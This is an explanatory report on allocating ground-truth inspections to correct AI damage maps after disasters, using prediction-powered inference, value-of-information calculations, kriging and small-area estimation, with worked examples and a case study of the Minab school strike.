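In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) fit a smooth curve that assigns an inclusion probability to each uncertainty score, instead of mixing two fixed rules. They choose the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. Because the curve is smooth, one badly wrong score can't push an item's inclusion probability far from those of similar items.

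OPAL also adapts the rule to the quantity being estimated. In its main test, that quantity was an odds ratio comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 with the odds in older patients. The dataset had 19,596 cases with chest X-rays and known diagnoses, and OPAL could use the diagnoses for 10 to 20% of them, or roughly 2,000 to 3,900. The effective sample size was nearly three times the number of diagnoses used.

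Much of this gain probably comes from simple stratification. Only 4,063 of the cases are under 40, and an enlarged heart is rarer among them, so they contribute most of the uncertainty in the ratio. The baseline samples the two age groups in proportion to their size. A stratified sample that used no AI but took 58% of its diagnoses from the younger group would have an effective sample size about 1.9 times the baseline's.

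Ma and Candès report three more tests on real data:

- For breast cancer, they compared how common an aggressive subtype is among Black and white patients, using 746 tissue images and budgets of 20 to 50%. The AI missed many cases among Black patients. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty was hardly better than ignoring the AI, while OPAL still gained, particularly with larger budgets.
- For 2,300 news headlines on global warming, they used similar budgets and a language model's stated confidence. OPAL with a rule fixed in advance did better than uncertainty-based sampling that kept updating its model.
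- For 9,802 proteins and budgets of 2 to 20%, every method that used predictions at least doubled the effective sample size. OPAL's lead over ordinary active sampling was smaller here, perhaps because the two groups were of similar size.

In the protein test, when there were fewer than 500 checks, the intervals from both kinds of active sampling sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have. The district has only 400 inspections, so its intervals may have the same problem.

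### Several AI systems at different prices

A satellite map costs almost nothing per building, but a drone survey or a large AI model that examines every photograph may be expensive. If so, the team has to decide how to split its budget between better proxies and ground-truth checks.

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve this for a fixed set of checks and a separate budget for AI ratings. Their method, MultiPPI, uses the checked items to estimate how strongly each AI's ratings correlate with the truth and with one another. It then calculates how many items each AI, or combination of AIs, should rate. In all three tests, the researchers had 250 checked items:

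- the share of conversations in which people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's, with a larger and a smaller Gemini model as raters;
- the share of correct solutions in a set of mathematical proofs, with one model that stopped thinking after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words;
- the share of factually consistent statements in AI-written biographies of 524 computer scientists, with up to three copies of a cheap model debating each other.

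With small budgets the method relied on the cheapest ratings, and it added more expensive ones as the budget grew. Its errors were lower than those of every simpler alternative at every budget. In the chatbot test, using the larger Gemini model alone was never the best choice, because its ratings cost more than the smaller model's and correlated no better with human preferences. In the proof test, longer thinking improved accuracy but did not generally reduce bias, so a more expensive AI may still need the same correction as a cheap one.

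MultiPPI sets how often to use each AI, but not on which items. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) introduces AM-PPI, which sends each item to a cheap AI, an expensive one or both, depending on the expected error. It then checks the item with a probability proportional to the expected error divided by the square root of the cost of a check, as in the cost-based form of Neyman's rule.

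They compared methods in 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget. The datasets were simulated measurements, AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results, incomes, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing calls. On average, their intervals were about 20% shorter than those from checks alone, while intervals from active inference with the more expensive AI were 12.8% shorter. Matching these reductions with checks alone would take roughly 56% and 32% more checks, respectively.

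The budgets don't count the fully checked items that Brawand and colleagues used to set up the method. A hospital that monitors the same AI every month can use the same setup for many estimates, but a relief team that produces one estimate after an earthquake might well use more checks on setup than the method saves.

### When uniform sampling does as well

Teams often receive check results one at a time and could use them to improve the AI as they go. Zrnic and Candès tested this on the Pew survey, starting with a model trained on only ten answers. Their method, which updated the model after every 100 new answers, needed about 30% fewer answers than uniform sampling for Biden's approval and 35% fewer for Trump's. But the model used with uniform sampling was never updated, so the reduction could come from choosing better items, improving the model, or both.

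Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, separated the effect of choosing checks by the AI's uncertainty from the effect of updating the model. They ran the original code on the same survey and changed only the weight given to uniform sampling. Full weight, which ignores the AI's uncertainty, gave slightly shorter intervals than the default even mix. Uniform sampling was also about as good, and often slightly better, on politeness ratings, wine reviews and a simulated dataset. In a further comparison, uniform sampling with a model that was never updated did worse than both an even mix and a nearly constant sampling rate. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to have come from updating the model.

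Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a constant rate is best among rules that don't depend on the item. This doesn't explain their experiments, because the even mix does depend on the item. A more likely explanation is that the uncertainty scores were too poor to be useful. Their result also doesn't affect the original tests with a fixed model, where both sampling methods used the same predictions.

For a few hundred checks after a disaster, the evidence favours grouping buildings into a small number of strata over giving each building its own probability of being checked. Strata can also use the AI's stated confidence, for instance by separating unflagged buildings it was unsure about from the rest. Because every building in a stratum is equally likely to be checked, a single confident mistake can't dominate the estimate unless the team gives its stratum very few checks. Individual probabilities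 make more sense when the team can make thousands of checks and the uncertainty scores have proved reliable on similar cases.

### A procedure for 400 inspections

The allocation formulas need the spreads, which the team doesn't know before it has inspected anything. A pilot sample provides rough values. In the district, the work could go like this:

1. **Make the lists.** Divide the buildings by what is known before any inspection, such as the AI's flag, its confidence or the type of building. Two or three strata are usually enough. With a minimum of 50 checks in each, 400 inspections could support no more than eight.
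2. **Set aside a reserve** of 40 inspections.
3. **Run a pilot.** Draw 40 flagged and 40 unflagged buildings at random. Record the result of each inspection and how long it took. A typical pilot finds 30 severely damaged buildings among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged.
4. **Estimate the spreads.** First add one damaged and one undamaged building to each group, so that a pilot without any misses doesn't produce a spread of zero. The shares become 31/42 and 5/42, and the spreads are 0.44 and 0.32.
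5. **Divide the 360 inspections.** If costs are equal, Neyman allocation gives 91 to the flagged buildings and 269 to the unflagged. Raise any stratum that falls below the minimum. If the inspection times differ a lot, use the formula with costs.
6. **Draw the main sample.** The pilot buildings count towards the totals, so the team still has to inspect 51 flagged and 229 unflagged buildings. Together, the two samples give an interval of about ±675.
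7. **Spend the reserve** by a rule written down beforehand. Using it for more random checks in the same proportions brings the interval to about ±640.

A poor pilot does little harm. About one pilot in twelve will find at most one miss among its 40 unflagged buildings. With exactly one, the team would inspect 123 flagged and 237 unflagged buildings, and the interval would be ±683 instead of ±675. (Combining the pilot with the main sample also causes a slight bias, since the pilot's results influence how many more buildings the team draws. With a main sample this much larger, the team can ignore it.)

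The minimum matters most in a stratum where the AI seems to make no mistakes. If *n* random checks find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 40 checks of unflagged buildings, that is 7.5%, or 1,200 missed buildings in the district. Even after 300 checks without a miss, there could still be 160. The usual formula would give an interval of zero width for that stratum, so the team should report 3/*n* as the upper limit instead. Olofsson and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 checks for rare map classes, which is enough to measure their precision reasonably well, but finding rare misses in a large class takes far more checks.

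The team can use the reserve to revisit a building that inspectors could not enter, since replacing it with an easier one next door would change the inclusion probabilities. It can also add checks in a stratum that turns out to contain more misses than the pilot suggested. It should not keep adding checks until the total looks plausible, because the interval would then no longer have its stated 95% coverage. If it uses part of the reserve to check particular buildings because their condition could change a decision, it should leave those results out of the random sample when it calculates the total.

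## Choosing checks that could change a decision

Neyman allocation assigns 294 of the district's 400 inspections to unflagged buildings because that split gives the shortest interval for the total. But a dispatcher with one truckload of tents needs to know which neighbourhood to send it to. If the district consisted of 20 similar neighbourhoods of 1,000 buildings each, every neighbourhood would get about 20 inspections, and the margin of error for its count of severely damaged buildings would be about ±140. If one neighbourhood had 200 such buildings and another had 300, the estimates would put them in the wrong order about one time in six. Many of the inspections would also go to places where no plausible result would change anyone's plans.

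### What a check is worth

A check helps a decision only if some possible result would lead to a different choice. Decision theorists measure this help as the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice after the check minus the expected result of the best choice now. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, write the same definition in terms of costs and subtract the price of the measurement to get its net value. After a disaster, the cost of the delay has to come off as well:

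net value = expected result with the check − expected result without it − cost of the check − cost of the delay.

Suppose one convoy can go to area A or area B, and the team wants it to reach as many damaged homes as possible. The AI estimates 800 damaged homes in A, with a standard deviation of 100, and 700 in B, with a standard deviation of 300. The errors are independent and normally distributed. Without a check, the convoy goes to A and reaches 800 homes on average.

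If the team could learn the exact number in B, it would send the convoy there whenever that number was above 800. The expected gain is the average excess over 800, counting zero when there is none:

gain = σ · [φ(*z*) − *z* · (1 − Φ(*z*))], with *z* = gap / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation for the area being checked, the gap is the 100-home difference between the two estimates, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of *z*. For B, *z* is 0.33 and the bracketed term is 0.254, so the gain is 300 × 0.254, or 76 homes. For A, *z* is 1 and the gain is only 8 homes.

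| The team learns exactly | Chance that the convoy's destination changes | Expected homes reached | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 800 | – |
| A | 16% | 808 | 8 |
| B | 37% | 876 | 76 |
| A and B | 38% | 882 | 82 |

The check should therefore go to B, the area that the current plan would skip. Checking A would change the plan only if A turned out to be much worse than expected, whereas B's estimate is more uncertain. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the check should go to A, even though the current plan already sends the convoy there. Checking B would leave the plan unchanged in 63% of cases. In the other 37%, the convoy would reach about 206 more homes on average.

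Real checks are inexact. If a quick drone flight over B had an error with a standard deviation of 300, it would be worth 44 homes, compared with 76 for an exact check.

An area can be very uncertain and still not be worth checking. A third area, C, might have an estimate of 200 damaged homes and a standard deviation of 150. Checking C would improve the estimate of the total for the three areas more than checking A would. But C would need four standard deviations more damage than expected to compete for the convoy, so for this decision the check is worth about a thousandth of a home. *Adaptive Local Kernels Formulation of Mutual Information* (2021) criticises random building surveys as inefficient and looks for "information-rich" buildings to inspect instead. The same caution applies there, because inspecting a building can reveal a lot about its neighbours without affecting any decision.

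The simple formula no longer works with many areas, several convoys and imperfect checks, so analysts simulate instead. They draw a possible check result, update the estimates, find the best plan for that result and record the improvement, then average the improvements over many draws. Friedli and colleagues point out that this is slow when only rare results would change the plan. One remedy is to simulate those results more often and give each less weight in the average, the same method as weighting inspected buildings by their inclusion probabilities.

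### Waiting for the answer

Suppose each hour of delay loses the equivalent of 20 homes. A two-hour flight over B is then worth 76 − 40 = 36 homes, before subtracting the cost of the flight. Waiting for a check is worthwhile only if it takes just under four hours or less. A five-hour survey on foot would lose 100 homes, so the convoy should leave for A at once instead. If the routes to A and B are the same for the first two hours, the convoy can set out while the drone is in the air, and the flight causes no delay.

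An hour's delay matters much less once the response moves from rescue to rebuilding. *Improving Post-Disaster Damage Data Collection to Inform Decision-Making* (Silva, Kalakonas and colleagues, 2018) proposes a timeline in which emergency data collection ends within two weeks, detailed damage assessment ends within seven to ten weeks, and recovery monitoring follows. It also describes MIRA, a standard rapid needs assessment with an initial stage in the first three days and joint data collection at two weeks. RAPIDA's 72-hour target fits MIRA's initial stage. Qehaja lists the questions RAPIDA should help answer, such as which roads to reopen first and which communities are most isolated.

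| Time after the disaster | Typical decision | Checks most likely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | Where to send search teams | A flight or phone call to areas with uncertain estimates |
| Up to 2 weeks | Who needs shelter, and which buildings can serve as shelters | Visits to unflagged homes, schools and clinics |
| Up to 10 weeks | How much reconstruction money to request, and which owners receive it | A random sample for the total, and a visit to each claimant's building |
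| Later months | Whether to keep funding a repair programme | Repeat visits to buildings reported as repaired |

In the first days after a disaster, a rough damage estimate for a whole area is more useful than an exact assessment of a single house. In Port-au-Prince, the quick count of collapsed buildings met this need. The building-by-building results came too late for rescue but early enough to plan reconstruction.

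Within weeks, the question changes from where the worst damage is to which homes people can safely sleep in. The 1,600 missed buildings in the district now matter more, because families may move back into them. Inspection speed matters too, since families stay out until someone has assessed their building. *Physics-Informed Feature Fusion and Structural Metadata Integration for Transferable Post-Earthquake Damage Classification* (2026) simulates a community of 80 concrete buildings where repair decisions have to wait for a manual inspection, unless the building has sensors that allow tagging in a tenth of the time.

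A finance ministry deciding how much to borrow for reconstruction needs the total, so the random sample from the earlier sections is the best set of checks for that decision. Paying the right owners, however, requires information about every claimant's building. Silva and colleagues found that the World Bank's standard damage and loss method lacks the detail needed to fund repairs by individual householders.

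### Actions that nobody can undo

Suppose the district's authorities consider demolishing every building the AI flagged so they can clear ruins quickly. At a precision of 75%, they would tear down 1,000 buildings that were not severely damaged. Correcting the total would not save any of them, because the correction gives the number of false alarms but does not show which buildings they are.

For a choice between acting and holding back, let *p* be the chance that acting is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the loss from holding back when acting would have been right. A perfect check avoids both kinds of mistake, so it is worth whichever expected loss the team would otherwise accept:

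value of a perfect check = the smaller of *p* · *L* and (1 − *p*) · *c*.

For a flagged building, *p* is 25%. Suppose wrongly demolishing it costs $40,000 and leaving a dangerous ruin standing costs $4,000. The expected loss is $10,000 from demolishing the building and $3,000 from leaving it standing. Without an inspection, the authorities should leave it standing, and an inspection is worth $3,000. If the action were only a notice that kept residents out until next week, a mistake might cost $1,000. The authorities should then post the notice without an inspection, which would be worth $250.

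An irreversible action has a large *L* because nobody can limit the loss afterwards. Checking a building after its demolition may improve the next decision, but it can't save that building. Inspectors therefore have to check each building before it is demolished. A low average error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out a mistake at a particular address. Demolition can still start before all 4,000 inspections are finished, as long as an inspector works one street ahead of the bulldozers.

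*A Resilience-based Method for Prioritizing Post-event Building Inspections* (Lenjani, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to the order of inspections. The method uses each building's construction and the strength of the shaking to estimate its chance of damage. It then weighs the cost of an inspection against the consequences of a wrong decision, including keeping people out of a safe building.

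### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, but the US target data still labelled the building as military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noted the changes in 2019 using a tool not linked to the official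 target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

The role of AI is in dispute. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, while Palantir, which makes the targeting platform Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's sources, who said that Maven recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blame the people who compiled the target list. These accounts are partly compatible, since people could have left a false label in the database and software could then have quickly passed it on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports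 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

Whichever account is right, a direct check would have taken little effort. Albergotti writes that a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have prevented the strike. If the earlier reviewers relied on the same outdated record, their reviews don't count as direct checks, any more than asking one AI model the same question five times would.

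An audit of a random sample would have given little protection. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten of 1,000 target records were wrong, a random audit of 100 would find one on average and none about a third of the time. The audit could show that the list was 99% accurate and still leave nine or ten wrong targets on it.

The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional step in US targeting that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone used it here. Commanders must distinguish civilian from military sites, whether or not a check looks worthwhile in a calculation of homes or dollars. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An armed force learns its error rate from such reviews, but they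 come too late to protect the people at the site.

### Keeping a random sample alongside

Choosing inspections because a decision depends on them will distort the estimate of the total if the team pools all its results. Suppose the team inspects 100 of a district's 20,000 buildings because decisions depend on them and finds 60 severely damaged. It also inspects 300 of the other 19,900 at random and finds 68 severely damaged. The pooled result is 128 out of 400, which scales up to 6,400 severely damaged buildings in a district that has 4,600.

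The team can fix this by counting each of the 100 buildings only for itself. It chose them with certainty, so their inclusion probability is 1, and the random sample represents the other 19,900. The estimate becomes 60 + 19,900 × 68/300, or about 4,570. The team can then use the AI's values for the 19,900 buildings to make the second term more precise, as before.

Random checks lost to decisions do make the interval wider, but not by much at first. With Neyman allocation, the district's figures are:

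| Random checks | Decision checks | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | ±640 |
| 360 | 40 | ±675 |
| 300 | 100 | ±739 |
| 200 | 200 | ±905 |

The right split depends on how much the team would lose from a poor total and how many urgent decisions are waiting, so no formula gives it for every response. Using every check for decisions would be a mistake even for a team that cared only about decisions, because the team also needs to know how large the AI's errors are. It can learn this only by comparing the AI's estimates with checks that nobody selected for their expected result. The convoy calculation depended on standard deviations of 100 and 300. If the standard deviation for A were also 300, checking A would be worth 76 homes instead of 8.

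The team can also choose some decision checks at random. If it has ten candidate shelters of similar importance and time to inspect five today, it can draw the five by lot. Each shelter then has an inclusion probability of 50%, so each inspected shelter counts twice in the total for the ten. Random selection would be wrong for a building that people are about to enter or demolish, because that building needs an inspection.

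Before inspectors leave, the team should record each building's inclusion probability, the reason for the visit and the version of the AI map in use. None of these methods work if the team has to reconstruct the probabilities from memory. If a dispatcher diverts an inspector, the team should also record which building the inspector missed, because that building is still part of the random sample and the team has to go back to it.

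## Turning sparse checks into a local damage map

The district's random sample raises the AI's count from 4,000 to about 4,600, but it doesn't show where the other 600 buildings are. Suppose two of the 20 neighbourhoods look the same on the AI map, each with 1,000 buildings, 200 of them flagged. In the first, on a hillside with many concrete houses, 180 of the flagged buildings are severely damaged and the AI missed another 200, so the true count is 380. In the second, 120 of the flagged buildings are severely damaged and the AI missed 10, so the true count is 130.

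Applying the district's precision of 75% and miss rate of 10% gives an estimate of 150 + 80 = 230 for each neighbourhood. This is 150 too low for the hillside and 100 too high for the other neighbourhood. These errors cancel across the whole district, so the total can be right even if every local estimate is wrong.

The team could rely on local inspections instead, but it would need roughly 3,000 to cut each neighbourhood's margin of error from ±140 to ±50. Alternatively, it could use information from other places that are nearby or have similar proxies.

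### Regression kriging, step by step

Kriging is a way of interpolating between measured points that mining engineers developed to estimate ore deposits. Regression kriging combines it with a regression on proxies, as Loos, Lallemant and colleagues do in *G-DIF*, a framework from 2020 for mapping earthquake damage. They divide the region into small cells and split the true damage *Z* at each location *s* into two parts:

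*Z*(*s*) = *m*(*s*) + *ε*(*s*).

The trend *m* is the damage that the proxies predict, and *ε* is whatever they fail to predict. (In this section a residual is therefore the surveyed value minus the trend, not minus the raw AI estimate.) The calculation has five steps:

1. **Fit the trend.** At the surveyed cells, regress the damage that inspectors found on the proxies *X*₁ to *X*ₚ. Then use the fitted equation, *m* = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + … + βₚ*X*ₚ, to predict the damage in every cell.
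2. **Compute the residuals** at the surveyed cells.
3. **Model how their similarity falls with distance.** For pairs of surveyed cells a distance *h* apart, take half the average squared difference between their residuals. This is the semivariance, and a plot of it against distance is called a variogram. Fit a smooth curve to it.
4. **Interpolate the residuals.** The estimated residual in an unsurveyed cell is a weighted sum of the known ones, Σ *λ*ₐ *ε*(*s*ₐ), with weights *λ*ₐ that add up to one.
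5. **Add the interpolated residual to the trend.**

The first step uses a regression to convert every proxy into the same unit, damage grades. Without this conversion, a radar index can't be read as an amount of damage. If a proxy doesn't help predict damage, its coefficient should be near zero, as it was for elevation in Nepal.

For the Nepal data, the fitted curve in step 3 gave a covariance between residuals of

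*C*(*h*) = *b* · exp(−*h* / *r*), with *b* = 0.83 and *r* = 9.4 km.

The correlation between two residuals is thus 81% at 2 km, 37% at 9.4 km and 5% at 28 km. *Phase Transitions in Collective Damage of Civil Structures under Natural Hazards* (2026) compared pairs of buildings after the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan and also found that residuals were positively correlated at short distances, even after accounting for shaking and building data.

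The weights in step 4 are the ones that minimise the expected squared error. They solve one equation for each surveyed cell *i*,

Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ *C*(distance from *i* to *j*) + *ν* = *C*(distance from *i* to the new cell),

where *ν* is a constant that makes the weights add up to one.

Take three surveyed villages, A, B and C, and an unsurveyed one, D. Suppose the trend predicts a damage grade equal to 1.5 plus 5 times the share of buildings the AI flags, and the residuals follow the Nepal curve.

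| Village | Position relative to D | Share flagged | Trend | Surveyed grade | Residual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km north | 30% | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0.714 |
| B | 5 km east | 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 0.204 |
| C | 15 km south | 40% | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 | 0.082 |
| D | – | 24% | 2.7 | – | – | – |

The interpolated residual for D is 0.714 × 1.0 + 0.204 × 0.5 − 0.082 × 0.6 = 0.77, so the final estimate is 2.7 + 0.77, or about 3.5. The correction moves D from below grade 3 to above it because the two nearest villages both had worse damage than their proxy values indicated.

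The weights depend on how close the surveyed locations are to each other as well as on their distance to D. If B stood right next to A, the two surveys would provide much the same information, and the weight that now goes almost entirely to A would be split between them.

### Nepal, 2015

After the April 2015 earthquake, Nepal's government commissioned engineers to grade every building in 11 mostly rural districts outside the Kathmandu Valley. By July 2016 they had graded 751,799 buildings on the same 1-to-5 scale that analysts had used in Haiti. Loos and colleagues used this census to test how good a damage map could have been two to four weeks after the earthquake.

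They divided the area into 80,200 cells about 290 metres wide and drew 100 of them at random. These contained 1,056 buildings, whose grades were the only ones the method used. The proxies were an engineering forecast, a map of shaking intensity, elevation, and a NASA radar map of lost coherence. The radar map covered about 40% of the area, so they fitted one trend for the cells it covered and another for the rest.

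In the unsurveyed cells, the mean squared error was 0.853, compared with 1.62 for the engineering forecast. The typical error, measured as the square root of these figures, fell from about 1.3 grades to 0.9. That is a clear improvement, but on a five-grade scale, an error of almost a full grade is still too large for deciding which villages need houses replaced and which need only repairs.

The researchers then varied the number of surveyed cells from 25 to 1,000 and drew 1,000 random samples of each size. With only 50 cells, the map had a lower squared error than the forecast in 99.7% of the simulations.

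Part of this advantage comes from how crude the forecast was. To compare it with the survey, the researchers had to convert it into whole grades, and it produced only the values 1, 3 and 4. The interpolation seems to have contributed little. The variance of the residuals around the trend was 0.83, about the same as the final squared error, and with 100 surveyed cells across 11 districts, most places had none nearby. Most of the gain probably came from fitting the proxies to engineers' findings on the ground.

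### The forecast was nearly right on average

For the region as a whole, the forecast's average error was only −0.056 grades. It was too high in some districts and too low in others, and these errors happened to cancel. Squared errors can't cancel, so the forecast looked poor cell by cell even though its regional average was excellent.

G-DIF's average error depends on which cells are sampled. With 100 random cells and a squared error of 0.853, it would typically be about √(0.853/100), or 0.09 grades, so G-DIF would estimate the regional average less accurately than the forecast in more than half of such samples. With 500 cells, the typical error is about 0.04, and G-DIF had a smaller average error than the forecast in 86% of the simulations of that size.

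A government still had no reason to trust the forecast for the total, because nobody knew beforehand that its errors would cancel. The errors also did not cancel locally. In Makawanpur, a district southwest of the Kathmandu Valley, the forecast was off by 0.904 grades on average, compared with 0.038 for G-DIF. G-DIF was more accurate in nine of the 11 districts.

A team that needs both a map and a total can estimate them separately. If it knows the inclusion probabilities, the residual correction gives an unbiased estimate of the total no matter how strongly damage clusters in space, as Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*. The team can then scale the map to that total. If the local estimates in the invented district added up to 4,300 and the corrected total were 4,590, multiplying every local estimate by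 1.067 would make them agree. But scaling does not correct the pattern on the map, and in this case it would raise even the estimates that were already too high.

### Maps of uncertainty

Kriging also produces a variance for each cell, which is the sum of the uncertainty in the trend and the uncertainty in the interpolated residual. For village D, the residual uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.52 grades. Far from any surveyed village, it would be at least 0.91, the square root of 0.83, because no survey is close enough to inform the estimate. A map of these variances shows where there are too few surveys, and Loos and colleagues suggest sending more surveyors there.

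Once the analyst has fitted the trend and the curve, however, the variance depends on where the surveyors went and on the proxy values, but not on what they found nearby. The calculation assumes that residuals behave the same way throughout the region. If the AI does unusually badly on the hillside because of its concrete houses, the uncertainty map will not reflect this unless the analyst models the hillside separately. The analyst can test the stated ranges more directly by leaving out some surveyed cells, predicting them from the others and checking how often the true values fall within the ranges.

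Users can also go wrong by treating the average grade of a cell as the grade of every building in it. Loos and colleagues did this to estimate repair costs, counting grades 4 and 5 as full replacement and grades 2 and 3 as repairs at 10% of that cost. They arrived at 315 billion rupees, close to the official 303 billion. But if half the houses in a cell have collapsed and half are barely damaged, the average grade is 3, so the method budgets 10% of the replacement cost when the true share is about 50%. The agreement on the total is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they took their unit costs from the same official assessment.

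### Four earthquakes compared

Loos, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of damage data integration*, repeated the test on four earthquakes where surveyors had later recorded the damage in detail. They ran 1,000 simulations for each, first with 100 surveyed places and then with the number they thought teams could reach in about a week:

| Earthquake | Places with known damage | Surveyed in a week | Damage measure |
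|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti 2010 | 2,353 cells of 100 m | 50 | Share of buildings collapsed |
| New Zealand 2011 | 58,426 buildings | 3,000 | Repair cost relative to value |
| Nepal 2015 | 28,190 cells of 300 m | 500 | Average grade |
| Italy 2016 | 660 buildings | 60 | Grade |

Checking even the 50 cells in Haiti would take 50 surveyors a week, because the cells contain about 7,250 buildings.

In all four places, G-DIF had a lower average squared error than any forecast or image-based damage map on its own. Its advantage was least consistent in Italy, where with some samples it did no better than the grades experts had assigned from satellite images.

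A much simpler method is to assign the field survey's average damage to every place in the region. The resulting map shows no differences between places, but it had a lower squared error than any uncorrected forecast or image-based map. Its error was still higher than G-DIF's.

This happens because squared error depends on a map's overall level as well as its ranking. A map can rank every neighbourhood correctly and still have a larger error than a flat average if it puts all of them two grades too low. But the ranking matters more for the first deliveries of aid, as with the quick count in Port-au-Prince. Some of the comparisons also put the forecasts at a disadvantage. The New Zealand forecast predicted the probability of collapse, while the survey measured repair costs. And an AI map can have a smaller error than a flat average, as in the invented district, where the squared error per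 building would be 0.13 for the AI and 0.177 for the flat average.

The most useful proxy varied from place to place. Shaking intensity was a fairly good predictor everywhere, even in Haiti, which had no seismic network to measure it. In New Zealand, the radar map did better than the forecast because it picked up areas where the soil had liquefied. In Nepal, where trees hid many of the damaged houses, the radar map did about as well as the forecast.

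### When the surveys are all in one place

With a random sample of 40 cells in Haiti, the proxies added little. Interpolating the field surveys alone, with no trend, gave about the same average error as G-DIF. When surveyed cells are spread across the city, every other cell is fairly close to some of them, and the nearby surveys already reflect most of what a weak proxy could add. Haiti's proxies were among the poorest of the four, so a better damage map might have helped more.

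Survey teams rarely get such a sample in the first week, so the researchers also drew the 40 cells from a single area of 54 cells, as if the teams could reach only one neighbourhood. Interpolation alone then underestimated the city's damage in every simulation, because far from the surveyed cells it predicted their average, and that neighbourhood had less damage than the city as a whole. In those places G-DIF used the trend, which still varied with shaking and with the volunteers' damage map, and its errors were markedly lower.

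Even so, G-DIF did better with the scattered sample than with the clustered one. The test also used only one cluster in one city. Applying a trend fitted in a single neighbourhood to other areas means assuming that the proxies relate to damage in the same way there, which would be a poor assumption for the hillside and its concrete houses.

Loos and colleagues recommend that a survey used for mapping spread its locations over the region and over the whole range of proxy values. Some locations should be close enough together to show how quickly the similarity of residuals falls with distance. Surveying every building in a few dozen small cells makes travel easier and gives a steadier local average than a single house would, but it makes the estimated total less certain. If damage within a cell has a correlation of 0.1, surveying 40 cells of ten buildings estimates the total only about as precisely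 as surveying 210 separately drawn buildings, according to the formula for AI judges with correlated errors.

### Small-area estimation

Governments usually distribute aid by municipality or ward, not by grid cell. For such units, statisticians have a method that needs no map of distances. Fay and Herriot published it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, and Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, review what has followed. The estimate for each area is a weighted mix:

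estimate = *γ* · local survey result + (1 − *γ*) · model prediction, with *γ* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ψ*).

Here *ψ* is the sampling variance of the local survey result, and *σ*² is the variance of the true values around the model's predictions. An area with more inspections has a smaller *ψ*, so its estimate gives more weight to the local survey result and less to the model's prediction.

In the district, 20 inspections per neighbourhood give a standard error of about 70 damaged buildings, so *ψ* is 4,900. Suppose the true counts are usually within about 40 of the AI map's predictions, so *σ*² is 1,600. Then *γ* is 1,600 / 6,500, or about 0.25. If the local inspections give an estimate of 320 damaged buildings and the map predicts 230, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 320 + 0.75 × 230, or about 252.

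The expected squared error of the mix is *γψ*, about 1,200 here. Its square root is 35 buildings, half the standard error of the local survey, so using the model reduces the error as much as quadrupling the inspections would. In practice the gain would be somewhat smaller, because the team has to estimate *σ*² from only 20 neighbourhoods.

In the hillside neighbourhood, inspections would give an average estimate of 380 damaged buildings, but the formula would lower this to about 267. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the method's defining weakness. For a given sampling variance, the method shrinks a truly unusual area by the same amount as one whose sample was merely unlucky. Rao and Rao describe versions that preserve large deviations by giving each area its own variance, but these suit studies with many areas. A team with 20 neighbourhoods would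 do better to send more inspectors to the ones where inspections and prediction disagree most.

A UN Statistics Division guide to poverty mapping reports that combining surveys with satellite and other geographic data improves estimates by as much as a sample three to seven times as large would. It also warns of sizeable errors in particular areas, especially those outside the sample. In a damage map, an area with no inspections has no local result to combine with the model's prediction, so its estimate is that prediction alone.

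This method can use the AI's values twice. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* first corrects each group's average with residuals from that group, which reduces *ψ*. It then mixes the corrected average with a model prediction that can also use the AI's values. In tests on a benchmark and on graded conversations with AI systems, this gave better estimates than correcting each group separately, and its 95% intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time.

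Data from neighbouring areas can also improve an area's estimate, as in kriging. Rao and Rao cite work on African health and population surveys in which satellite data were only weak predictors, but modelling the similarity between adjacent areas still made the estimates considerably more accurate than those from the local surveys alone.

### AI damage maps as the proxy

AI systems now produce building-by-building damage maps that could replace the forecast in the trend. In a competition organised by the European Space Agency and the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", more than 261 teams built models to detect earthquake damage. *Artificial Intelligence for Earthquake Response* (2026) reports that the best reached an F1 score of 0.71. The AI in the invented district would score 0.70.

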